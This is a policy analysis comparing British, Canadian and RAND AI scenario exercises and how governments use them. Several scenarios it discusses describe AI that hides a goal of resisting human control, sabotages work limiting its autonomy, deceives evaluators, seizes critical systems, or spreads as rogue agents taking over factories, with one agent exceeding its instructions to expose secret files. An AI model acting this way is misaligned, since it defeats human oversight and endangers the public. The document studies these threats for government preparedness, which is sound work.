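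The office created Take-Off by merging the two most dangerous scenarios of 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, because they overlapped. In this scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls access, and China is close behind. The leading system has acquired a goal of resisting human control during training, which its developers neither intended nor noticed. It hides this goal, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and gains control of critical systems because officials in an arms race dismiss the warnings.

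This is why safety in the most advanced scenario fell from 4 to 1. The old score of 4 fit poorly with a story in which evaluators could not tell whether the system was deceiving them. The office left that question open in 2023, but in Take-Off the system does deceive them. The change also ended the link between access and safety, since the set now includes tightly held AI that is unsafe. The set still has no scenario with open access and high security.

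Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only scenario in either set that combined the highest capability with the widest access, and the only one in which people made little use of very capable AI. The merger removed both combinations. In the 2026 set, progress has slowed in the most open world, and in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight systems. A counter-terrorism official who wants to plan for extremely capable AI that anyone can download now has to use the older report.

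Take-Off and Transformation Economy also differ in what they assume about demand. Unemployment is high in both and higher in Take-Off, but Take-Off's economy grows about as fast as in the post-war boom. GO-Science assumes that in that scenario, wealthy owners' spending and a wave of investment will make up for what the unemployed no longer buy. In Transformation Economy nothing makes up for it, and growth suffers. The economics of mass unemployment are uncertain enough to justify trying both assumptions. But because the assumptions differ, comparing the two scenarios doesn't show that more capable AI would protect the economy.

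### What a score of 1 means

The two sets of scores use different scales. The office defines 1 and 5 as the limits of what seems plausible by 2030 at the time of writing, and those limits moved because AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. The annex still compares scores across the two sets, reporting that one "fell" or another "rose".

The office cut the capability score for "Wild West" from 3 in the 2023 set to 1 in the 2026 set, but the newer scenario describes much more capable AI because the scale changed. In the 2023 set, a score of 1 meant gradual improvement on the chatbots of the day. The systems in "AI Disappoints" struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close supervision. The old "Wild West" had moderately capable AI, which scored 3 for convincing video, text and voice cloning. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 means AI that writes nearly all code, outperforms experts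 in software engineering and cybersecurity, and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. It still needs people for open-ended work and cannot reliably retain new skills.

The scoring of adoption changed in the same way. A score of 1 in 2026 still means widespread use, because hundreds of millions of people had already started using AI by then. The top score of 5 on security still allows for some malicious use, because the office thinks complete prevention is impossible.

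A high score is not always good. The office plots each scenario on a six-sided chart, and a high score for labour displacement stretches the shape just as a high score for security does. The text descriptions for readers who cannot see the charts call Slow Burn "weak" on displacement because most people keep their jobs in that scenario.

### The reasons behind the design

Both sets leave out any new policy by the British government, so that officials can use them to examine what a policy such as a licensing law for AI models would change. GO-Science concedes that a government which did nothing until 2030 would be implausible. The scenarios are a baseline for comparison, and anyone who reads them as the office's expectations will come away too gloomy.

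The rule proved difficult to keep in 2026. In Augmented Growth, allies including the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems, so Britain must have helped to set them. A team testing a proposal for such standards would find its policy already in force. The scenario also has the best security score in the set, partly because of government action, so comparing it with the others exaggerates how well things might go if Britain did nothing.

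The office also declined to give the scenarios probabilities. GO-Science distinguishes risk, which more data can reduce, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The UK government argued in 2023 that quantitative forecasts of AI rest on assumptions that may leave out relevant factors, often draw on a narrow pool of experts, and work better when combined with qualitative insight. Probabilities that add up to 100% would also require scenarios that exclude one another, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several.

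These are fair reasons for not putting a percentage on each story, but weaker reasons for giving no odds at all, and the office does imply some. In its key findings for 2026, it expects a few companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier. It also expects AI to become the main source of growth in British productivity, which counts against Slow Burn. Readers can infer a rough ranking from these remarks, but not how confident the office is in it. Probabilities for narrower events, such as open models coming within six months of the best closed ones by 2028, would have been more useful to a department deciding how much to spend.

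The 2023 set included no benign future because its scenarios left out government policy. Most of the experts believed that AI would go well only if governments acted, so they would have seen a good outcome without government action as wishful thinking. GO-Science described a positive future separately, as a goal.

GO-Science also tested the scenarios on the public. A research company, Thinks, brought together 32 people in three places for two workshops each. Participants put safety above everything else and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits. They liked AI Disappoints best because in it, one said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". GO-Science acknowledged that the design had probably influenced their answers, though participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios. With 32 people and scenarios built around problems, the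 exercise is poor evidence of what the British public wants from AI, but it suggests that people can see AI's failure as the safest choice when no scenario describes a good future. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

The assumption that more capable AI will be more widely used may have the largest practical consequences. GO-Science reasons that reliability creates new uses and earns trust. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores 3 or more on capability scores 4 or 5 on adoption. GO-Science lists this among the limitations and accepts that restricted access, law and regulation, or the habits and culture of organisations could hold back adoption of excellent systems, which would also protect jobs. No scenario explores that possibility, although it is one of the more awkward ones for a government that hopes to save money by putting AI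 into public services, because the savings would not arrive even though the technology worked.

### Stress-testing a policy

Stress-testing means running one proposed policy through every scenario to see where it would fail. GO-Science supplies a blank grid with the scenarios across the top and four questions down the side. The team asks what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain and lose, and what the government should start, stop or change now.

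Suppose a law gave the AI Security Institute eight weeks to test any leading model before its release in Britain, and the power to block a model that fails. A team might fill in the grid for the 2026 set as follows.

| Scenario | What helps or hinders the law | Result in 2030 | What to change now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slower progress gives testers time to keep up, but companies hit by a market correction resent the cost | Works, though it prevents few disasters | Shorten the test for minor updates |
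| Open Frontier | Developers in many countries publish models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards | Fails: the institute cannot block a file that is already everywhere | Test models after release too, and spend more on cyber defence |
| Augmented Growth | Several suppliers want to sell in Britain, and allies apply similar standards | Works well | Arrange for allies to accept one another's tests |
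| Transformation Economy | Britain depends on two American companies and has little leverage over them | Works on paper, but ministers dare not block a model, and the worst harm is unemployment | Negotiate access while there are more suppliers, and plan separately for job losses |
| Take-Off | The American partnership uses its best system for months before allies get even limited access, and the system hides its goals | Fails: the test comes too late, and the system passes it | Seek access during development, and prepare critical services to run without AI |

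Asking who gains and loses reveals another problem in Open Frontier. Law-abiding British firms wait eight weeks for a model that criminals and foreign competitors use immediately.

Skilled government testers are useful in all five scenarios, so that part of the proposal is worth keeping. The weak part is the trigger, which is based on the assumption that danger begins when a company releases a product in Britain. In Open Frontier the release may happen abroad and nobody can reverse it, and in Take-Off the danger begins inside the company developing the model. A better proposal would be to fund the testers first, let them examine models that are already public, and seek an agreement with Washington about systems that companies use internally. Officials could also track the delay between a model's first internal use and its public release, and give Take-Off more attention if that delay grows.

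This law does reasonably well in two of the grid's scenarios and badly in two, but this doesn't show how likely it is to succeed, because nobody chose the scenarios in proportion to their likelihood. The grid's entries are also opinions, so another team might argue that testers in Take-Off would catch the deception, and the narrative would not show which team was right. A successful law would also change the scenario it is being tested in, for example by raising the scenario's security score. GO-Science deals with this only by asking teams whether their proposal makes some futures more likely.

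The office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, a team works backwards from the future it wants for 2030, separating the steps that Britain controls from those it can only influence. The other exercise introduces a shock: a policy that everyone expected to work fails, a trend that everyone expected to continue ends, or an event that nobody expected occurs. The office's examples of unexpected events include a welcome one, worldwide agreement on AI safety standards.

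### Use in government

The office wrote the 2023 scenarios for the AI Safety Summit, and their clearest documented use was there, where the short versions were part of the background reading. DSIT stated, however, that its discussion paper did not represent government policy. In the summit's Bletchley Declaration, the participating countries recognised the importance of managing AI risks together. That is consistent with the office's finding that every scenario would be easier to manage with more cooperation, but so many people were recommending cooperation in 2023 that the scenarios can be given little credit for the declaration.

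GO-Science reports that departments across government have since used the scenarios to stress-test policies and that they are "in regular demand". It does not say how many exercises have been run or name a policy that changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade-press article about the new set, describes the recommended exercises but gives no example of a department running one.

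The exception is the Department of Health and Social Care, whose work GO-Science presents as a case study. The department took Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and examined what they would mean for patients, staff, equity, the health system and social care. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios. The work shows that a department can adapt the general scenarios to its own field. The case study describes the method but does not report which strategies failed the test or what the department did about them.

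The department also made the test easier by leaving out both scenarios in which AI progress slows. It treated advanced AI as a given because, it argued, the question for the health service is how to deploy, govern and benefit from the technology. But AI in Slow Burn, one of the omitted scenarios, is very capable by any earlier standard. It is not widely adopted, partly because public opposition deters some organisations from using it in sensitive fields, and healthcare is the first such field GO-Science names. A health strategy that counts on savings from AI would be in more trouble in Slow Burn than in any of the three scenarios the department chose.

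## Canada's intelligence assessments and AI security workshop

Between 2023 and 2026 the Canadian government produced, or helped to produce, three accounts of where AI may lead. Intelligence analysts wrote a two-page list of risks, a think tank and the prime minister's department ran a one-day workshop on scenarios, and a federal foresight office imagined daily life in a society full of AI. The three groups started from different questions, whereas Britain's two sets of scenarios shared most of their critical uncertainties. Each Canadian group found dangers that the others missed or mentioned only in passing.

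### The AI Risk Inventory

The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, has an Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that uses secret and public information to assess foreign trends. The secretariat is policy-neutral, so its analysts describe threats and leave the response to others. In May 2023 the secretariat produced the AI Risk Inventory, a "placemat" of short text boxes, after consulting academics, companies, other departments and Canada's Five Eyes allies. The Foreign Interference Commission (2024), a public inquiry into other states' meddling in Canadian politics, later released it.

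The analysts judged that states, extremists or criminals would "almost certainly" use AI for five purposes. They were much more cautious about the results.

| Almost certain use | What the analysts left open |
|---|---|
| Creating and spreading disinformation and deepfakes | Whether campaigns will reach more people and influence them more |
| Strengthening cyberattacks | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI |
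| Targeting and watching people | How far AI will improve predictions of what individuals do and what persuades them |
| Improving military capability | How armies will use AI in a conflict, and how much human control they will keep |
| Making and spreading weapons | Whether AI can overcome every barrier to a chemical or biological weapon |

The five confident judgements were safe predictions, because each comes true as soon as somebody uses AI for the purpose it describes, even if the attempt fails. Researchers have scored other Canadian intelligence forecasts for accuracy, but the Inventory gives no deadlines against which to score its judgements.

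Separating the use of AI from its effect was still sensible, as the first row shows. Two years later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025) found that AI tools played a pervasive role in political disinformation. Their effect on voters is harder to establish. According to Global News' *Why Hogue thinks disinformation is democracy's greatest threat* (2025), Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led the inquiry, called information manipulation the biggest single risk to Canadian democracy. Yet she also found that disinformation had little, if any, effect on the results of the 2019 and 2021 elections, both held before ChatGPT was released.

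The Inventory's other page covers society at large. The analysts expected that AI would displace many workers and that governments would keep falling behind. They warned that the country could come to rely on brittle systems that a handful of firms controlled and nobody could yet test properly. They also saw "a likelihood of unexpected and unintended leaps in capability", which would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". They didn't suggest which capabilities might leap, how far, or what signs to watch for.

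### Thirty combinations in Ottawa

The Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) hosted a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, mainly about leaps in AI capability. CIGI is a think tank that has received money from the Canadian and Ontario governments and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who led the project at CIGI, published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* in 2026. Participants received a background paper with the scenarios beforehand, so they responded to futures that the organisers had already designed, whereas in the usual method experts first choose the critical uncertainties.

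The first of the organisers' three variables was capability gain, for which they described five trajectories.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on some abilities that AGI would need |
| Fast | Much more capable, and on course to pass human ability at everything within years or decades |
| Accelerating | AGI, possibly because AI has automated much of AI research |
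| Exponential | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks |

The second variable, controllability, was high or low depending on whether users can reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The third was whether there were many leading developers with similar systems, two close rivals, or one with an unassailable lead. Combined with the five trajectories, these variables give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios.

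| Scenario | Capability | Control | Leading developers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Stall | High | Many | Criminals and terrorists misuse AI as it spreads through the economy |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Mostly high | Many | Countries fall behind if they adopt too little AI, and become dependent or lose control if they adopt too much |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | High | Two or more | War between the companies or states that control ASI |
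| Hyperpower | ASI | High | One | Permanent global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Low | One or more | Human extinction or disempowerment |

They preferred extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They left out AGI, arguing that it would be a brief stage because a developer could run many copies at high speed and soon reach ASI. This is a large assumption. Shortages of chips or electricity might hold AI near human level for years. A government would then face mass unemployment and AGI in several armies without any ASI, and none of the five scenarios would help it much.

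They also dropped every combination of weaker AI and low control, reasoning that weaker systems seem easier to control and that people adopt reliable systems more widely, which makes misuse a bigger problem. But they describe current chatbots as far less reliable than older AI tools, and cite experiments in which current models deceived people. They therefore dropped the combination closest to what they could already observe, which was poorly controlled AI below human level.

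Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider controllable ASI highly unlikely by 2030, but they kept it in the scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. This is a good use of a scenario, since it lets participants accept the optimists' main assumption and work out what would follow. In Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, engineers have solved the control problem, but the world still faces war or tyranny. The drawback was the time these two scenarios took up. The organisers split them by who owned the ASI, so four of the day's seven group discussions concerned a kind of future the organisers thought unrealistic.

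### Where participants resisted

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The appendix on the discussions mostly attributes views to "some participants" or "one contributor", so readers can't tell how many people agreed, or whether intelligence officials and AI researchers saw things differently.

Several participants questioned the power that the scenarios give to ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that anyone who controls an ASI has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not. In the group discussing an American monopoly, some replied that energy, supply chains and costs would limit that power. Others argued that many global problems persist for lack of political will, which an ASI would not necessarily supply. In the closing session, several people wanted to look for an ASI's weaknesses before assuming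 it was unbeatable. A participant in the group on rival companies instead suggested that human governance might become irrelevant once ASI far exceeded human understanding, in which case the scenario's assumption of control would fail.

The group on an American monopoly also said that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain ASI, whether or not the belief is true. Several participants considered nuclear war the first and main risk. To anticipate such an attack, an intelligence agency would have to track what foreign leaders believe about AI, which none of the three variables covers, as well as what their engineers have built.

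Another group discussed a Chinese monopoly, which differs from the American one only in who owns the ASI. The group identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several thought an American ASI would be less dangerous because the United States was an ally with similar values. When someone suggested that American politics might change the alliance, some answered that Canada could only hope to stay on good terms with whoever developed ASI there. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out these assumptions but mention no red team that might have challenged them, for instance by listing what an American government with ASI could demand of Canada.

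Many members of the group on rogue ASI thought that planning might fail because people cannot imagine what such a system would do. The group discussed destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. It also proposed isolated networks, stockpiles and paper-based backups, which would help in other disasters too.

One person observed at the end of the day that the riskiest scenarios had ASI in the fewest hands. The group discussing AI Stall had worried instead that wide access would give criminals abilities that once required expertise. Wider access to AI may therefore reduce the risk of tyranny but increase the risk of terrorism, and the workshop did not settle how to balance the two risks.

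### From discussion to recommendation

Cass-Beggs and da Mota present the need to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years, as the workshop's "overarching finding". Participants wanted preparation to start immediately, but they took the five-year horizon as given because the organisers had set every scenario in 2030 and put ASI in three of the five. The evidence for that horizon comes from outside the workshop, including the pace of progress, AI companies' predictions and forecasts on prediction markets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI in that time would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This is a reasonable argument for planning given the stakes, but the 5% is only an illustration, and the workshop produced no estimate of its own.

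Two CIGI researchers wrote the report on the exercise, and they caution that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organisation. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, reports that the exercise itself "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, which makes this sound like a joint verdict by officials and experts.

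Some recommendations also go further than the discussions they were based on. According to the executive summary, participants proposed preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The appendix records support for international agreements to avoid uncontrolled ASI, but no proposal to halt AGI. Participants may have made that proposal in comments on the draft, but the appendix doesn't show that the group as a whole supported it.

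Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which suit one scenario. They then argue that governments may need to implement both kinds as soon as possible. This loses much of the benefit of the sorting, because some of the bets conflict. One bet for the AI Stall scenario is to promote rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for Precarious Precipice is to agree international limits on overall adoption if necessary. A government could prepare for both, but it could not fully carry out both at once. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" but do not estimate it.

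### Policy Horizons' four societies

*Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, starts from ordinary life. The office's staff had run two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, so it knew the security scenarios when it published its own. It reviewed the literature, spoke to officials and AI experts, and then wrote four scenarios, none of which depends on a particular level of AI capability or number of developers.

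In AI Everywhere All at Once, sensors and AI agents observe and judge people almost everywhere, and many have accepted the end of privacy. In Wired for Connection, people rely on AI agents for friendship, therapy and romance. In Algorithms in the Shadows, institutions have rushed to deploy unreliable systems, and victims of errors struggle to find out who is responsible. In Automation's Ripples and Riptides, AI transforms most jobs without fully automating them, and some companies have to rehire the workers they replaced.

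Comics and invented documents, two of them dated 2035, show how the harms come about. In one comic, a woman's brother looks after her son while she works nights. Her landlord's AI system records him as an unknown man and lowers her score, then lowers it again when it treats the boy's toys as evidence of an undeclared tenant. The system shares the data with other landlords, whose software rejects her applications. She has good credit and pays on time, but never learns what went wrong. A civil servant reading this can see several places to intervene, such as the data sharing, the automatic rejection and the missing explanation.

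One country could experience all four scenarios at once, so they are not alternatives to one another. All four are based on the assumption that AI spreads widely. They can help a department anticipate side effects of adoption, but not decide how much to spend if adoption might stall or if AI might greatly surpass people.

### What each set of questions revealed

| Risk | AI Risk Inventory | Ottawa workshop | Policy Horizons |
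|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign disinformation | One of the five almost certain uses | One form of misuse among several | Unreliable content floods the internet, but no foreign state appears |
| War between great powers | A mention of unintended escalation | Central to Hypercompetition | Absent |
| AI acting against its users' wishes | Opaque, unpredictable systems, but no takeover | A full scenario, at the level of ASI | Small domestic incidents |
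| Unfair automated decisions | A short warning about bias | Barely mentioned | A full scenario |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Absent | Raised by participants | A full scenario |

The Inventory focused on what hostile people would do with AI, which left little room for unintended harm. The workshop covered how powerful AI would become, who would have it and whether they could control it, so its scenarios mostly involve states, companies and ASI. Policy Horizons examined how AI would change daily life and left out armies. But participants in Ottawa repeatedly raised emotional attachment to AI systems, although it was not among the variables or on the organisers' list of areas that AI might affect.

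Algorithms in the Shadows partly fills the gap left when the workshop dropped the case of weaker, poorly controlled AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota generally assume, as GO-Science did in Britain, that reliability drives adoption. They acknowledge that competition might push organisations to use unreliable systems, but they did not build a scenario around this possibility. Policy Horizons Canada built one in which institutions adopt faulty AI because it is cheap and easy to use.

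Neither organisation gave much attention to cases between everyday consumer problems and threats to all of humanity. In one of Policy Horizons' comics, a father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon, and it pays for the coupon with his biometric data. In the workshop's last scenario, an ASI deceives all of humanity. Precarious Precipice gives only a few lines to an intermediate case, in which an AI agent in a ministry's network exceeds its instructions and exposes secret files. A security department would probably need a plan for that case sooner than for either extreme.

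### What officials did with the work

According to the Foreign Interference Commission's *In Camera Examination Summary*, the secretariat's readers include the prime minister, cabinet ministers, the most senior civil servants and allied agencies, although each product has its own distribution list. Martin Green, who headed the secretariat until July 2024, recalls in the commission's *Interview Summary* that the Inventory attracted significant interest, but neither document links the Inventory to a decision.

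Lisa Ducharme, the secretariat's director of operations, called the Inventory "a snapshot in time" and described a red-team exercise that followed it. Intelligence and policy officials met staff from Elections Canada and the Leaders' Debates Commission to examine the narrow question of how AI could threaten or strengthen election security. They considered misuse that had already occurred and misuse that might come next. The secretariat shared the resulting report with its Five Eyes partners for comment before finalising it. Bridget Walshe, another official at the Privy Council Office, told the inquiry that the government was using the work in its operations, for example to identify and take down deepfakes. Walshe gave no figures and was describing colleagues' work, but this is the clearest documented use of any of the Canadian products.

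The Ottawa workshop brought its scenarios directly to security officials, and several participants said it was the first time such a mixed group had discussed the subject. They proposed an "AI mission office" and international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed responses when a system crosses a threshold. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not report that the government adopted either proposal. Policy Horizons offers its scenarios as an aid to thinking and gives no specific policy guidance. It lists possible consequences for privacy, health, jobs and other fields, but leaves departments to work out which of their policies would fail.

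## RAND's crisis exercises on artificial general intelligence

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are set just after something has gone wrong, in a world that otherwise looks much as it does today. The president's advisers have to recommend a response. The exercises begin earlier than the scenarios given to most groups at the Ottawa workshop, in which superintelligent AI had already transformed the world.

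The exercises are part of an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI that RAND launched in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that the initiative accepts AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility", without committing to a date. They argue that assuming the opposite could leave the United States with no ideas if AGI arrived.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that the US government probably won't deal with AGI mainly through policies it adopts in advance, because AGI's effects could be so large and are so hard to specify. They think it is more likely to respond to one crisis after another. If that is right, officials can prepare by working out which plans and tools they would want in a crisis, and an exercise is an inexpensive way to find out. "Infinite Potential" is also the name of RAND's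 exercise platform, and all the after-action reports share the title.

### Two hours and two turns

Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and runs the meeting.

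In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers their questions. The players discuss what the United States should aim to achieve, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or moves in an unexpected direction, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first decisions. Some sessions end with a round of backcasting.

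RAND writes the second turn in advance, as is common in tabletop exercises, so a group that shut down half the country's networks in the first turn would get the same bad news in the second as a group that did nothing. The exercise therefore can't test whether a response works. It can only show what participants wanted to do and what they found they lacked when they tried.

RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology, politics and the weaknesses of computer networks have otherwise barely changed. This assumption lets officials draw on what they know about existing laws, agencies and rivals, but it also makes the country weaker in the exercise than it might be in a real crisis. If one AI system could attack networks all over the world, other developers would probably have systems nearly as good, and defenders would have been using them to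 find and repair flaws.

While the players talk, notetakers listen for key issues (the judgements on which the recommendations depend), capabilities (tools the players wish they had) and playbooks (plans they wish somebody had already written). For example, if a player proposes switching off every delivery robot in California and nobody knows how many there are or who could do it, a notetaker could record an issue (which machines are exposed?), a capability (a way to switch them off remotely) and a playbook (who gives the order, and to which companies). The player didn't explicitly ask for any of these, but RAND instructs notetakers to include what the discussion implies as well as what people say outright. The lists therefore depend partly on the notetakers' judgement.

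The players need no preparation, which makes it easier for busy officials to attend. RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups, and its analysts then compare the notes from all the runs and write an after-action report.

### An older method

*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how RAND applied its "The Day After ..." method, which it had used to study the spread of nuclear weapons, to information warfare. The secretary of defense set up a board on information warfare in January 1995, and RAND was asked to help it identify the main policy questions. Between January and June, RAND ran an exercise six times with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. In the scenario, Iran and the United States go to war around 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia, and the fighting extends to computer networks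 in America.

Participants in 1995 faced several of the same problems as those thirty years later. The United States might not know that an attack was under way, who was behind it or how they were doing it. Participants also split over whether to combine domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence to find out. However, they were more sceptical about shutdowns. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis. Every group in RAND's exercise on rogue AI wanted to shut things down, probably partly because that scenario included cars, drones and robots that could kill people directly.

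Molander and colleagues noticed that participants almost always came to consider the problem more serious as the exercise went on. The same had happened to them, and they attributed it to the number of hard problems that had no known solution. Spending hours on a vivid scenario about an attack might have had the same effect even if the danger were small, and the exercise offers no way to separate the two explanations.

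One of their main recommendations was to study a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning under attack. Participants found the idea very attractive, but the organisers had introduced it in the exercise, so its popularity was weaker evidence than if several groups had arrived at it independently.

### Robot Insurgency

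Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They set it in late 2025 or early 2026, even closer to the present than usual. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody can establish who is responsible.

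All four groups spent time on possible culprits, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition against them | A desirable member of the coalition |
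| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, in China as well as America, before the agent spreads | Indispensable partner |

Players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. If the players blamed China for a rogue agent's attack, Beijing would prepare for war and stop sharing information, and the agent would spread through both countries. If they blamed a rogue agent for a Chinese attack, Washington would ask its attacker for help and might reveal which American networks are weakest.

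The first response conflicts with the other two much more than they conflict with each other. Campaigns against terrorists and against a rogue agent would use different tools, but both need China's help, and a government could start both at once. Investigators could therefore settle most of the choice by establishing whether the Chinese government was responsible, even if they could not yet name the attacker. Smith and colleagues do not draw this distinction, which would make attribution easier than their discussion suggests.

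Some actions made sense whoever was to blame. Players called them "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, especially those for command and communications
- isolate data centres that the attackers may have compromised
- prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles

The label is slightly too favourable, because isolating a data centre may cut off a hospital or a bank that depends on it, and players elsewhere in the exercise admitted they didn't know what their emergency measures would do to the economy. None of the three actions requires a decision about China.

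Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and their uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This makes the first problem more worrying. Early in a crisis, officials would know least about who had attacked and what would come next, so they would be most ready to use force when they were most likely to use it against the wrong party.

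The third obstacle was practical. All four groups concluded that the government had a poor ability to shut down vulnerable machines across the country. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems but didn't know which those were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general categories for a list of infrastructure to protect. Companies own most of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches, since an attacker who controls a robot's software could make it ignore a command sent over the network. In two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

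The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which also came up in the Ottawa workshop. Every group also considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for it. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that cooperation would use.

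In the two runs that discussed the public's role in the crisis, some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery and might escalate the damage. They agreed only that the government should have its messages ready.

Many players thought that by this stage an effective response might be close to impossible. They therefore prioritised what the government could do beforehand: build the capacity to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, make infrastructure more resilient, and write a detailed response plan. Their pessimism depended on how far the organisers let the agents spread. If the agents had reached only three data centres, the players might have found a good response in the second turn and asked for quite different preparations.

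The confirmation also came sooner and with less ambiguity than it might in a real crisis. Players went from no culprit to a certain one within a week, so they never had to act on a 70% chance that China was innocent. Real officials could face that uncertainty for months.

### Fifty seats

Smith and colleagues divide the players into four groups. The principals were senior officials of the kind who might attend the real committee, and the analysts came from RAND, other think tanks and universities.

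| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 seats went to current or former American officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the first three runs, analysts outnumbered officials 33 to 6. The third run consisted mostly of junior analysts and included one person who had worked in government. When Smith and colleagues write that participants "in all exercises" wanted something, they are combining one group of experienced officials with three groups made up mostly of analysts.

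The mix of participants is useful. If a junior analyst and a former deputy secretary both find that they can't choose a response without knowing who attacked, the difficulty is probably not specific to one profession. But the published findings do not separate the views of officials from those of analysts, or of current officials from former ones, so a reader couldn't tell if, for example, the fourth group had been much more reluctant than the others to blame China.

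RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, then turned to agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by other invitees or by its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown interest in the subject. The current officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. This is a sensible way to find informed participants, but it is likely to leave out officials who consider AGI a distraction. Such officials would be present in a real crisis and might spend the first hour disputing the briefing.

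None of the four categories covers people who run power companies, make robots or operate data centres, whereas the 1995 exercises included industry. Players kept concluding that the government could do little without such companies, but no participant could tell them what a company would agree to or how long a shutdown would take.

### China's moonshot, an engineered virus and lost jobs

The other scenarios led players to different questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

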